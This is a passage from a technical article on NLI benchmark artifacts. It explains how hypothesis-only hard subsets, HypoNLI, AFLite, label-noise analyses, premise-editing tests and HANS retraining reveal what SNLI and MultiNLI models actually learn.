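The three hard examples are hard for different reasons. "Cats" and "animal" point to the wrong label, which misleads a model that relies on them. "The dog catches the ball" has no cue, and the classifier guessed wrong. If the correct label had been entailment, the same guess would have put the pair in the easy subset. A hard subset therefore contains both pairs with misleading cues and pairs without informative cues, and an easy subset contains some pairs that the classifier guessed correctly by luck.

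Whether a pair is hard also depends on its premise, although the classifier receives only the hypothesis. The premise "The beach is deserted" entails the hypothesis "Nobody is on the beach", but the classifier would still predict "contradiction", so the pair would be hard.

The classifier used to sort the examples scores 0% on the hard subset and 100% on the easy one by construction. Random guessing gets about a third of the hard examples right. The labels in SNLI's hard subset are nearly balanced. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018) counts 1,058, 1,135 and 1,068 pairs for the three labels, so always giving the most common label would score 35%.

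### The 2018 results and the size of the subsets

Gururangan and colleagues trained three models, DA, ESIM and DIIN (Densely Interactive Inference Network), on the complete training data, then scored them on the full test sets and on their easy and hard parts. DIIN was the most accurate of the three. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Model | Full | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
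| SNLI | DA | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 |
| SNLI | DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 |
| MultiNLI matched | DA | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| MultiNLI matched | ESIM | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| MultiNLI matched | DIIN | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | DA | 72.1 | 56.2 | 85.7 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | ESIM | 73.1 | 58.9 | 85.2 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | DIIN | 76.5 | 64.4 | 86.8 |

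The size of each hard subset follows from these scores. If *h* is the hard share of the test set, then full accuracy is *h* × hard accuracy + (1 − *h*) × easy accuracy, which gives

*h* = (easy − full) / (easy − hard)

For DIIN on SNLI this is (93.4 − 86.5) / (93.4 − 72.7) = 6.9 / 20.7, or one third. The other two models give 32% and 33%. The exact count in *Grounded Textual Entailment* is 3,261 hard pairs out of 9,824, which is 33.2%. (The test set has 10,000 pairs, but some have no majority label.)

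For MultiNLI, all three models give a hard share of 45% on the matched set and 46% on the mismatched set. These shares are slightly below fastText's reported error rates of 46.1% and 47.7%. Rounding can't explain all of the difference, so the split may have come from a slightly different version of the classifier.

Gururangan and colleagues attribute most of the models' success to the easy examples, which is true partly because most examples are easy. Easy pairs make up 67% of the SNLI test set and about 72% of DIIN's correct answers on it. The accuracy gap is stronger evidence, since every model scores at least 20 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. Two thirds of DIIN's errors on SNLI are in the hard third of the test set.

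The better models outperform the weaker ones mainly on the hard pairs. On matched MultiNLI, DIIN is 8.3 points more accurate than DA on the hard subset and 2.3 points more accurate on the easy one. On SNLI, the differences are 3.3 and 1.0 points. The easy subsets leave less room for improvement, but the better models' lead doesn't come only from exploiting hypothesis cues more thoroughly.

### Test-hard and development-hard

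The original hard subsets all come from test data. SNLI's test labels are public, and the Stanford NLP Group offers the SNLI hard subset as a download. Because MultiNLI's test labels are not public, Williams and colleagues link to separate online evaluations for its matched and mismatched hard subsets.

To avoid this step, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, built hard sets from MultiNLI's development data, whose labels are public. They used the same method, training fastText on the hypotheses and keeping the examples it misclassified.

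| Hard set | Selected from | Pairs | How to get a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | test data | 3,261 | download |
| MultiNLI matched, test-hard | test data | about 4,400 | online submission |
| MultiNLI mismatched, test-hard | test data | about 4,500 | online submission |
| MultiNLI matched, development-hard | development data | about 4,500 | download |
| MultiNLI mismatched, development-hard | development data | about 4,700 | download |

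The MultiNLI sizes are estimates. The test-hard estimates use the shares calculated above. The development-hard estimates use the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' fastText classifier on the development sets (53.7% matched and 52.5% mismatched), so the sets that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues released may differ somewhat in size.

The two versions give different scores for the same model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues evaluated an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on both:

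| | Full development | Development-hard | Full test | Test-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 84.41 | 76.56 | 84.11 | 75.88 |
| Mismatched | 84.53 | 77.55 | 83.51 | 75.75 |

On the mismatched data, BERT scores 1.8 points higher on development-hard than on test-hard. Some of that gap doesn't come from how the hard subsets were selected, because BERT also scores a point higher on the full development set than on the full test set. With about 4,600 pairs in each hard subset, sampling alone could also produce a gap of up to roughly 1.7 points. The gap is still larger than the 1.7 points that the best debiasing method in the same paper gains on mismatched development-hard. Comparing one method's development-hard score with another's test-hard score could therefore make a useless method look good or hide a real gain.

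Papers don't always make clear which version of the hard subset they use. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) uses "MNLI-hard" for the original test-hard sets, while *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports results on matched development-hard. A dataset page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, uses "MNLI-Hard" for a third set, from *HypoNLI*, which has only 371 pairs.

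That page describes a benchmark from a second paper by the *HypoNLI* group, *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). The benchmark has ten test sets, mostly drawn from existing ones and given new names. SNLI's hard subset became PI-CD ("partial input, classifier detected"), and the *HypoNLI* set became PI-SP ("partial input, surface patterns"). Later papers such as *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) also use these names.

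The training data matter as much as the version. BERT scores 72.2% on SNLI's hard subset when trained on MultiNLI, as in the benchmark paper, and 80.3% when trained on SNLI, as in *HypoNLI*. The model trained on MultiNLI also had to handle an unfamiliar dataset, so its lower score isn't a sign that it relies more on hypothesis cues.

### What changes with a stronger classifier

A better hypothesis-only classifier makes fewer errors and so produces a smaller hard subset. RoBERTa, a BERT-style model with improved pretraining, is considerably better than fastText at this task. In the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on hypotheses alone and it scored 60.4% on MultiNLI's mismatched development set, against 52.5% for fastText in *HypoNLI*. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports 72.0% for a larger RoBERTa on SNLI's development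 set.

Using RoBERTa to sort the mismatched development data would thus reduce the share of hard examples from 47.5% to 39.6%. At least a sixth of fastText's hard examples would become easy, and more would if RoBERTa fails on some pairs that fastText gets right. So "hard" means that one classifier failed, and a hard subset may still contain cues that a stronger classifier could use.

A hard subset also depends on whether the classifier has already trained on the hypotheses it sorts. *SMoA* (2023) uses a hypothesis-only RoBERTa to select a hard training set from MultiNLI's training data. The set has 45,000 pairs, or 11% of the training data, although RoBERTa's error rate on new hypotheses is about 40%. The set may be this small because the classifier had trained on the same pairs and memorized many of their labels. The round total could also mean that the set is a sample of a larger one. In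 either case, it is not comparable with the evaluation subsets.

### Selection by phrases: HypoNLI

The phrases in *HypoNLI* give another way to choose hard examples, and they make the reason for each choice visible. Liu and colleagues searched the training hypotheses for phrases of one to three words that occur in at least 50 examples. They kept a phrase if more than 80% of its occurrences in SNLI had the same label, or more than 70% in MultiNLI, where the cues are weaker. Some of the phrases reflect the workers' habits more than logic. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses with "video games" are contradictions.

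An evaluation pair is hard if every such phrase in its hypothesis points to a wrong label, and easy if every one points to the correct label. Liu and colleagues leave out pairs with conflicting phrases or no such phrases. If we go by the four single words, only one of the five invented hypotheses above, the one about cats, would still be hard. "Nobody" would make its pair easy, and "outdoors" and "animal" fall below the 80% threshold.

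One hard example has a premise about a bare-chested man who fits his head and arm into a toilet seat. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The word "no" is associated with contradiction (82.7%) and "his way" with neutral (82.4%), but the example is labeled entailment, which is questionable because a bare chest can have hair on it.

Strict selection leaves few examples:

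| Data | Hard | Easy | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 327 | 1,760 | 3.3% |
| MultiNLI matched development | 410 | 1,032 | 4.2% |
| MultiNLI mismatched development | 371 | 1,085 | 3.8% |

(The *HypoNLI* paper's wording suggests the opposite order, but the later benchmark paper gives the size of the mismatched hard set as 0.37 thousand.)

Liu and colleagues tested six SNLI-trained models on their own hard set and on the fastText hard set. Four are shown here, with accuracy in per cent. InferSent is an older network that turns each sentence into a vector separately, then compares the two vectors.

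| Model | Full SNLI test | fastText hard subset | HypoNLI hard set | HypoNLI easy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 69.3 | 58.9 | 97.2 |
| ESIM | 87.6 | 75.2 | 68.2 | 97.7 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 80.3 | 71.2 | 98.2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 98.9 |

All four models score 7 to 10 points lower on the HypoNLI hard set. This is expected if the models rely on these phrases, because the cues in this set always mislead, while the fastText subset also contains pairs without useful cues.

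On MultiNLI the difference is much smaller. BERT scores 75.0% on the mismatched HypoNLI set and 77.55% on mismatched development-hard, though the second score is from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' BERT, which was also about a point better on the full data. The mismatched HypoNLI set has only 371 pairs, so the margin of error on its score is more than four points either way, and there may be no real difference. The HypoNLI sets are too small to measure gains of one or two points, which are common in work on debiasing.

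### Selection with both sentences: AFLite

Several other methods use both sentences, so they can also catch cues like word overlap. One groups similar pairs and selects those whose label is in the minority within their group. According to a dataset page on Hugging Face, it selects 2,044 of the 9,815 matched pairs and 2,035 of the 9,832 mismatched pairs in MultiNLI's development data, about 21% of each. Cosma and colleagues (2024) sort NLI test sets into three levels of difficulty using training dynamics, or how a model's predictions for an example change during training, according to the description of their code on Ecosyste.ms.

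AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes whatever a simple classifier can predict from a strong model's internal representation of a pair. Le Bras and colleagues applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training pairs, then set those pairs aside. For each remaining pair, record the list of numbers that RoBERTa computes just before its output layer.
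2. Split these pairs at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on the recorded numbers for one part, and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Repeat step 2 with many random splits. A pair's predictability score is the share of its predictions that were correct. If a pair was in the second part ten times and the classifiers got it right nine times, its score is 0.9.
4. Remove the pairs with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that their scores reach a chosen threshold.
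5. Go back to step 2 with the pairs that are left. Stop when too few of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

The repetition makes the remaining pairs harder. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the pairs left after the full procedure, compared with 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of pairs in one pass with a single model.

Unlike the hard subsets, AFLite changes the training data as well as the evaluation data. A score on a hard subset shows how a model with ordinary training does on selected pairs. After AFLite, the model has also been trained on filtered pairs, and on far fewer pairs in total. The next table shows development accuracy in per cent for the full data, a random sample and three filtered versions, each made with a different model in step 1.

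| | Full SNLI | Random sample | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The random sample shows that only about 4 of the 30 points RoBERTa loses are due to the smaller training set. On MultiNLI, Le Bras and colleagues report a similar fall, from 90.3% to 66.2%. Even the strictest filter leaves some cues in the hypothesis, since RoBERTa gets 48.5% of the filtered SNLI pairs right without the premise.

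The choice of model for the filter also affects how models compare. BERT is 1.3 points behind RoBERTa on the full data, 5.6 points behind on data filtered with RoBERTa, and 9.6 points behind on data filtered with BERT. Filtered data seems to be especially hard for the model that supplied the filter's features, so using it to compare that model with another can be unfair to that model.

Human accuracy, which Le Bras and colleagues measured from SNLI's five original annotations per pair, also falls by ten points. They acknowledge that AFLite may discard examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. A pair can have a high predictability score because it contains an artifact or because the inference is simple.

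## What failure on a hard subset shows

NLI models lose a lot of accuracy on the hard subsets, but even the lowest-scoring model in the 2018 results must have used some information from the premise. It scored 55.8%, whereas random guessing would score about a third and a model that gave the same answers as the fastText classifier would score 0%. The usual explanation for the drop, that models rely on the hypothesis alone, therefore can't be right. Gururangan and colleagues made the slightly more careful claim that models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis".

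A low score on the hard subset is weaker evidence for the milder version than it looks, though that version may well be true. A model that makes the best possible use of both sentences can still do far worse on hard pairs, and so can a model that never makes a mistake, if some of the labels are wrong. The hard subset may also have its own patterns, which can raise or lower a score.

### Sometimes the best guess ignores the premise

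Suppose that 80% of the pairs with a certain kind of hypothesis are contradictions. For simplicity, the other two labels count as one here. A hypothesis-only classifier answers "contradiction" for all of these pairs, so the 80% it gets right are easy and the 20% it gets wrong are hard. Suppose also that another model receives the premise as well and interprets it correctly 75% of the time, whatever the true label.

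When the premise seems to point away from contradiction, the model has either misread the premise of a contradiction, which happens in 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of all pairs, or correctly read the premise of a pair that is not a contradiction, which happens in 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%. Contradiction is still the better guess, with a probability of 20/35, or 57%, so the model should answer "contradiction" every time, just like the classifier.

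If the model reads premises correctly 90% of the time, the two figures become 8% and 18%, and the best guess follows the premise.

| Invented example | Premise evidence 75% reliable | Premise evidence 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of contradiction if the premise points to it | 92% | 97% |
| Chance of contradiction if the premise points away from it | 57% | 31% |
| Best guess | always contradiction | whatever the premise points to |
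| Accuracy on easy pairs | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on hard pairs | 0% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 90% |

The model switches from the hypothesis cue to its reading of the premise when that reading becomes more reliable than the cue, which happens here at 80%. A modest improvement in reading can therefore raise the hard score from 0% to 90%, even if the model retains everything it learned about the cue.

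The model in the middle column uses the premise, which moves its estimated probability of contradiction between 57% and 92%, but this never changes its answer. If it let the premise decide its answer, it would score 75% on both subsets and five points lower overall.

Real data mix premises that are easy to interpret with ones that are difficult. If half the pairs in the example were of each kind, the best possible guesses would score 95% on the easy subset and 45% on the hard one. Even a model that weighs all its evidence correctly would then show a 50-point gap. This would also fit the 2018 results, in which the better models outperformed the weaker ones mainly on hard pairs.

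This is only a partial defence of the models. The 80% reflects how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and a model that relies on it will make avoidable mistakes on text from elsewhere. A drop on the hard subset is therefore still a sign that the model uses hypothesis cues, but it doesn't show whether the model neglects the premise or gives it a sensible weight for this dataset.

### Wrong and disputed labels

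A mislabelled pair is more likely than a correctly labelled one to end up in the hard subset, because a classifier that has learned anything useful will tend not to predict a wrong label. In another invented example, 10% of 1,200 pairs have the wrong label, and the hypothesis-only classifier picks the true label two thirds of the time. When it misses, it is equally likely to pick either of the other two labels, so it matches the label given to a mislabelled pair one sixth of the time.

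| Invented example | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 720 | 360 | 1,080 |
| Wrong label | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Share with a wrong label | 2.7% | 21.7% | 10% |
| Score of a perfect model | 97.3% | 78.3% | 90% |

A model that always gives the true label would score 19 points lower on SNLI's hard subset than on its easy one. The 2018 models scored 20 to 23 points lower, so the next step is to find out how many of SNLI's labels are wrong.

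The most direct evidence is a hand check in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, in which at least two annotators examined each of 527 SNLI test pairs, including 176 from the hard subset. For example, they rejected the entailment label on a pair whose premise describes a muzzled greyhound running around a track and whose hypothesis adds that it is racing other dogs. In the whole sample, they judged 7% of the entailment labels, 16% of the contradiction labels and 2% of the neutral labels wrong. For the hard pairs, the reported figures are 6%, 10% and 1%.

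The hard subset probably has more wrong labels than the easy one, although at first sight it has fewer. The figures work as shares of all the sampled pairs with each label, hard or easy. On that reading, about 30 of the 176 hard pairs had a wrong label (17%), compared with about 14 of the 351 easy ones (4%). Taking the figures as shares of all 176 hard pairs gives the same 30. They can't be shares of the hard pairs with each label, because one wrong label among the 58 hard neutral pairs would already be 1.7%.

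That is close to the invented example. It would limit a perfect model to about 83% on the hard subset and 96% on the easy one, a gap of 13 points. DIIN, the best of the 2018 models, scored 73% and 93%, so wrong labels could explain more than half of its gap. RoBERTa's 82.7% on the same hard subset would about match a perfect model's score. These numbers are rough, because the 17% has a margin of error of about six points either way. A model can also score above the supposed limit by learning to reproduce mistakes that annotators make consistently.

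Estimates for SNLI's training data are similar to the 8% error rate in the whole sample. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability RoBERTa gave to each pair's label, averaged over several passes through the training data, and looked for wrong labels among the pairs with low averages. To decide what counted as low, they changed 1% of the labels in another dataset and trained a simple classifier to recognise the changed examples. The classifier flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 training pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. These rates imply that about 6% of the training data is mislabelled or ambiguous, though the 4% is based on only two pairs.

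The validation of the two datasets supports the same conclusion. According to figures collected in *OCNLI* (2020), a majority of five people overruled the author's label on 6.8% of the validated pairs in SNLI and 5.6% in MultiNLI. The evaluation data already include these corrections.

#### Pairs on which people disagree

A majority of three out of five annotators can easily arise by chance. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took development pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed and collected 100 new labels for each. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral.

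The next table gives their results for these low-agreement pairs. The human rows show how often the majority of another 100 people agreed with the label, on a sample of 200 pairs from each dataset. The model is the larger version of RoBERTa, trained on both datasets.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs relabelled | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Majority label changed | 25% | 32% |
| People, scored on the old labels | 77.5% | 66% |
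| RoBERTa, scored on the old labels | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| People, scored on the new labels | 94% | 86% |
| RoBERTa, scored on the new labels | 78.7% | 63.5% |

RoBERTa has more left to learn than its score on the old labels suggests. It does about as well as people on those labels, but people agree with the new labels far more often than it does. Many of its errors on disputed pairs were therefore real ones that the unreliable old labels had hidden.

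The changed labels make up 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's matched development set. The true error rates are probably higher, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel pairs with four or five matching votes. They found that model accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

Annotators sometimes disagree without anyone having made a mistake. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 of these MultiNLI pairs and explain every label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. On 188 of the pairs (37.6%), someone rejected one of their own earlier judgements. But even after the annotators withdrew the labels they no longer stood by, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different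 labels each. So on many pairs, a model can be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

Nie and colleagues did not sort their pairs into hard and easy, so their results don't show directly that disputed labels are more common in the hard subsets. The closest evidence comes from *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used 18 different models to filter evaluation data with AFLite and found unusually low annotator agreement on the remaining examples. With one of the strongest models as the filter, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI examples, and the ranking of models depended heavily on which filter was used. AFLite can also remove straightforward inferences that a hypothesis-only classifier would get wrong. The fastText hard subsets keep those inferences, so they should contain a smaller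 share of disputed pairs than the AFLite-filtered sets.

Disputed labels are also common among the problems that models all get wrong. *MERGE* (2025) reports that there were only 30 SNLI and MultiNLI problems that every tested model got wrong, and that annotators disagreed widely on 66% of them. In one, the premise describes two people signing copies of books, and the hypothesis says the book is their latest novel. Three of five annotators called this entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they have written, but the premise doesn't establish that the book is a novel or their latest.

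### Patterns that the classifier misses

Removing easy pairs can also create new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of the word "no", which is typical of contradictions. If one removes all the contradictions that contain it, "no" occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and so becomes a sign that the pair is not a contradiction. They raised this as a problem for filtering training data, but it also affects evaluation on a hard subset. Even without the premise, a model that has learned the original cue will do worse than chance on the remaining pairs that contain "no", and one that has learned to answer against the cue will do better.

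The effect could be large. The classifier's answer is wrong on every hard pair, so anyone who knew that answer could rule it out, guess between the other two labels, and score 50% without seeing any premises. That is well above the 33% that seems to be chance.

Hard pairs may also contain cues that a model can use only when it sees both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built altered versions of SNLI in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* to show how badly a hypothesis-only test can fail. In one version, they copied each pair three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance on this version, because every hypothesis occurs equally often with each label. But a model that receives both sentences can get every pair right by giving the premise as its answer.

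A premise-only classifier would discover that trick, so they designed a second version that defeats both kinds of classifier. It adds one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination gives the label:

| Premise code word | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
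| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so one code word alone does not help predict the label. In the strictest form of this dataset, the nine combinations are the only examples, so any classifier that receives only one half of the input scores at chance, even though the task involves no inference.

These datasets are artificial, but Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SNLI itself. Their BERT model scored 70.1% with only the hypothesis and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. The extra 4.5 points are equal to 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. (For this experiment, the hard pairs were those that their own BERT classifier missed, not those that fastText missed.)

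In one of the newly solved pairs, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The most similar training pairs were contradictions in which the premise described children smiling at a camera and the hypothesis said a child was crying. Feng and colleagues call the cue an artifact because "camera" looks useless to a person. That may be a little strong, since children in front of a camera often smile, but the word doesn't settle whether this boy is crying. The model got the pair right by association, and the answer would still count as a success in its hard score.

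### Changing the premise

A more direct test of whether a model uses the premise is to change the premise and keep the hypothesis the same. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this for 300 SNLI test pairs whose original label was predictable either from the hypothesis alone or from an unordered collection of words and short phrases from both sentences. They rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct.

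For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. The new premise, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara, entails the hypothesis. A model that relies on the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

The smaller version of RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, had these accuracies on the edited pairs, with 50 pairs for each change of label:

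| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited pairs, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Part of that difference probably comes from the labels. A second person labelled the edited pairs independently, and the reported agreement corresponds to matching labels on roughly 85% of them. The word-based model that helped select the pairs scored 16%, so the edits did not simply introduce new words that gave away the answer.

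Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model does use the premise. Their results support this for most kinds of edit, but not for neutral pairs that became entailed, where RoBERTa labeled only 21 of 50 correctly. This may be because neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, such as a purpose. The new premise has to support all of them, and the model may still predict "neutral" if it has low confidence in one.

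They also point out that using the whole input is necessary but not sufficient for inference. Even the model that relies on the code words in Feng and colleagues' second dataset uses both sentences.

Editing by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. Their test works as follows:

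1. Take the pairs that a model labels entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with a premise from a randomly chosen pair. The two sentences should now be unrelated, which makes the correct label neutral.
3. Count how often the model changes its answer, averaged over five random premises per pair.

The researchers checked 50 of the new MultiNLI pairs by hand and judged that the label should change in all of them. In SNLI, neutral was correct for only 70% of the 50 pairs they checked, so they left that dataset out. SNLI's captions describe similar scenes with similar people, and annotators assume that both sentences describe the same photograph, so a random caption about a man at a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about a person hiking.

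On MultiNLI, most fine-tuned models changed their answer on only about two thirds to four fifths of the pairs:

| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.4% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 78.8% | 68.6% |
| T5 | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| T5 v1.1 | 46.9% | 79.4% |
| Flan-T5 | 81.8% | 77.1% |

The larger BERT gave the same answer on more than a third of the pairs after the premise became irrelevant. In five of the six model families, the larger version changed its answer less often than the smaller one, so more capable models were not generally more responsive to the premise.

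Elazar and colleagues also tested models by prompting them, without further fine-tuning. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, changed its answer on 92.9% of the pairs with no examples in the prompt and on 62.0% with nine, even though the examples improved its ordinary accuracy. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark's labels, but this alone would not explain why it did so much better without examples. The largest Flan-T5 model they prompted, a version of T5 already fine-tuned on 1,836 tasks, changed its answer on almost 99% of the pairs, with or without examples.

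These results can be consistent with those of Srikanth and Rudinger, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two tests give the model different evidence. An edited premise strongly supports a new label. A random premise supports neither entailment nor contradiction, so a model that combines the premise with a prior from the hypothesis will tend to rely on the prior. Such a model could respond well to the edits and badly to the swaps. Its response to the swaps would still be a mistake, because an unrelated premise is a good reason to answer "neutral".

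Some models that kept their answers may still have compared the sentences both times. A model that has learned to treat sentences about different things as contradictory will give a contradiction and its swapped version the same label, and the test counts this as ignoring the premise.

The mistake is also easy to train away. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labelled neutral to the training data, the larger T5 changed 99.7% of its answers, up from 71.5%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But a high score on this test, as on others, can come from a shallow heuristic. Randomly paired sentences share few words, so a model that answers "entailment" only when word overlap is high would do very well on the swaps but fail on HANS.

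### Counting losses as well as gains

Accuracy on a hard subset leaves out the easy pairs that a model gets wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, argue for reporting such losses as well. Their subject is AI judges that try to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong, but the argument applies equally to NLI. They compare a judge with a simple predictor that uses only a superficial cue. The judge's gains, *G*, are the share of all cases that it gets right and the predictor gets wrong, and its losses, *L*, are the share for which the reverse is true. Cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so

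accuracy of the judge − accuracy of the predictor = *G* − *L*

In one test, a simple predictor always blamed the last step and was wrong in 45 of 168 cases. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 27 of those 45 "hard" cases, or 60%, but missed 39 cases that the predictor got right. It was therefore worse overall by 12 cases, or 7.1 percentage points, despite its apparent improvement on the hard cases.

For NLI, the gains (*G*) are the hard pairs a model gets right and the losses (*L*) are the easy pairs it gets wrong, both as shares of the whole test set. For DIIN on SNLI, where a third of the pairs are hard, *G* is about 24 points and *L* about 4. DIIN is therefore more accurate than the classifier, and it reaches 73% on the hard subset while getting few easy pairs wrong.

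A higher hard score doesn't guarantee higher overall accuracy. In the first invented example, a model whose evidence from the premise is 75% reliable could follow that evidence every time and raise its hard score from 0% to 75%. Its overall accuracy would fall by 5 points, because it would gain 15 points on the hard pairs and lose 20 on the easy ones. Someone who looked only at the hard subset would miss this drop.

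## What failure on HANS shows, and how much scores vary between training runs

The first models tested on HANS predicted entailment for almost every hypothesis made of the premise's words. They may have failed because they cannot represent the difference between "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", or because MultiNLI has very few pairs where that difference affects the label. HANS itself may be at fault, if its sentences are so unusual that people would struggle with them too. A score from a single training run can also be misleading, because BERT's accuracy on parts of HANS can change by tens of points when researchers change only the random seed.

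McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models failed mainly because of their training data. Earlier work had found that pretrained BERT is good at choosing between singular and plural verbs, which requires it to distinguish a sentence's subject from its object. Their fine-tuned BERT still scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, and they thought it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased that knowledge. However, SPINN learned from the same data as DA and ESIM and did somewhat better on the non-entailed pairs, so MultiNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics that only certain models pick up.

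### Retraining on HANS-like examples

To test their suspicion, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty subcases, none of which occurred in HANS. They added these pairs to MultiNLI's training data, making it about 8% larger, and retrained all four models. The table gives accuracy in per cent after retraining, with MultiNLI accuracy before and after.

| Model | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after |
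|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

Accuracy on the entailed pairs was still at least 92% in every part. ESIM's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 1% or 2% to 100%, so its earlier failure can't have been due to an inability to use word order.

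DA, by contrast, ignores word order, so no amount of training could teach it to separate many of the overlap pairs. Its failure on those pairs does come from the model itself. DA could still reach 100% on the non-entailed constituent pairs, because a single word such as "probably" often determines their label.

A model trained this way could get a perfect score by learning thirty templates rather than the grammar. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the subcases out of the added data and testing on those six. Sometimes they left out both the entailed and non-entailed versions of a construction. The next table shows BERT's accuracy, in per cent, on the omitted subcases after training on MultiNLI alone and after training on MultiNLI plus the other 24 subcases.

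| Construction left out | Entailed, before | Non-entailed, before | Entailed, after | Non-entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (overlap part) | 100 | 25 | 100 | 97 |
| Relative clauses (overlap part) | 99 | 18 | 100 | 84 |
| Adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably" | 100 | 8 | 96 | 84 |
| Clauses after verbs such as "remembered" and "said" | 99 | 22 | 43 | 98 |
| Clauses after words such as "because" and "unless" | 100 | 50 | 3 | 100 |
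| The other clause in such sentences | 100 | 0 | 97 | 17 |

The first three rows show real transfer. BERT must have learned the difference between "certainly" and "probably" before the extra training, because none of the added pairs used those adverbs. In the fifth row, the 100% on non-entailed pairs is misleading, because BERT now labeled nearly every clause following these words as non-entailed, including the entailed ones after "because". Before the extra training, it had labeled all of the entailed clauses and half of the others as entailed, so it separated the two better then.

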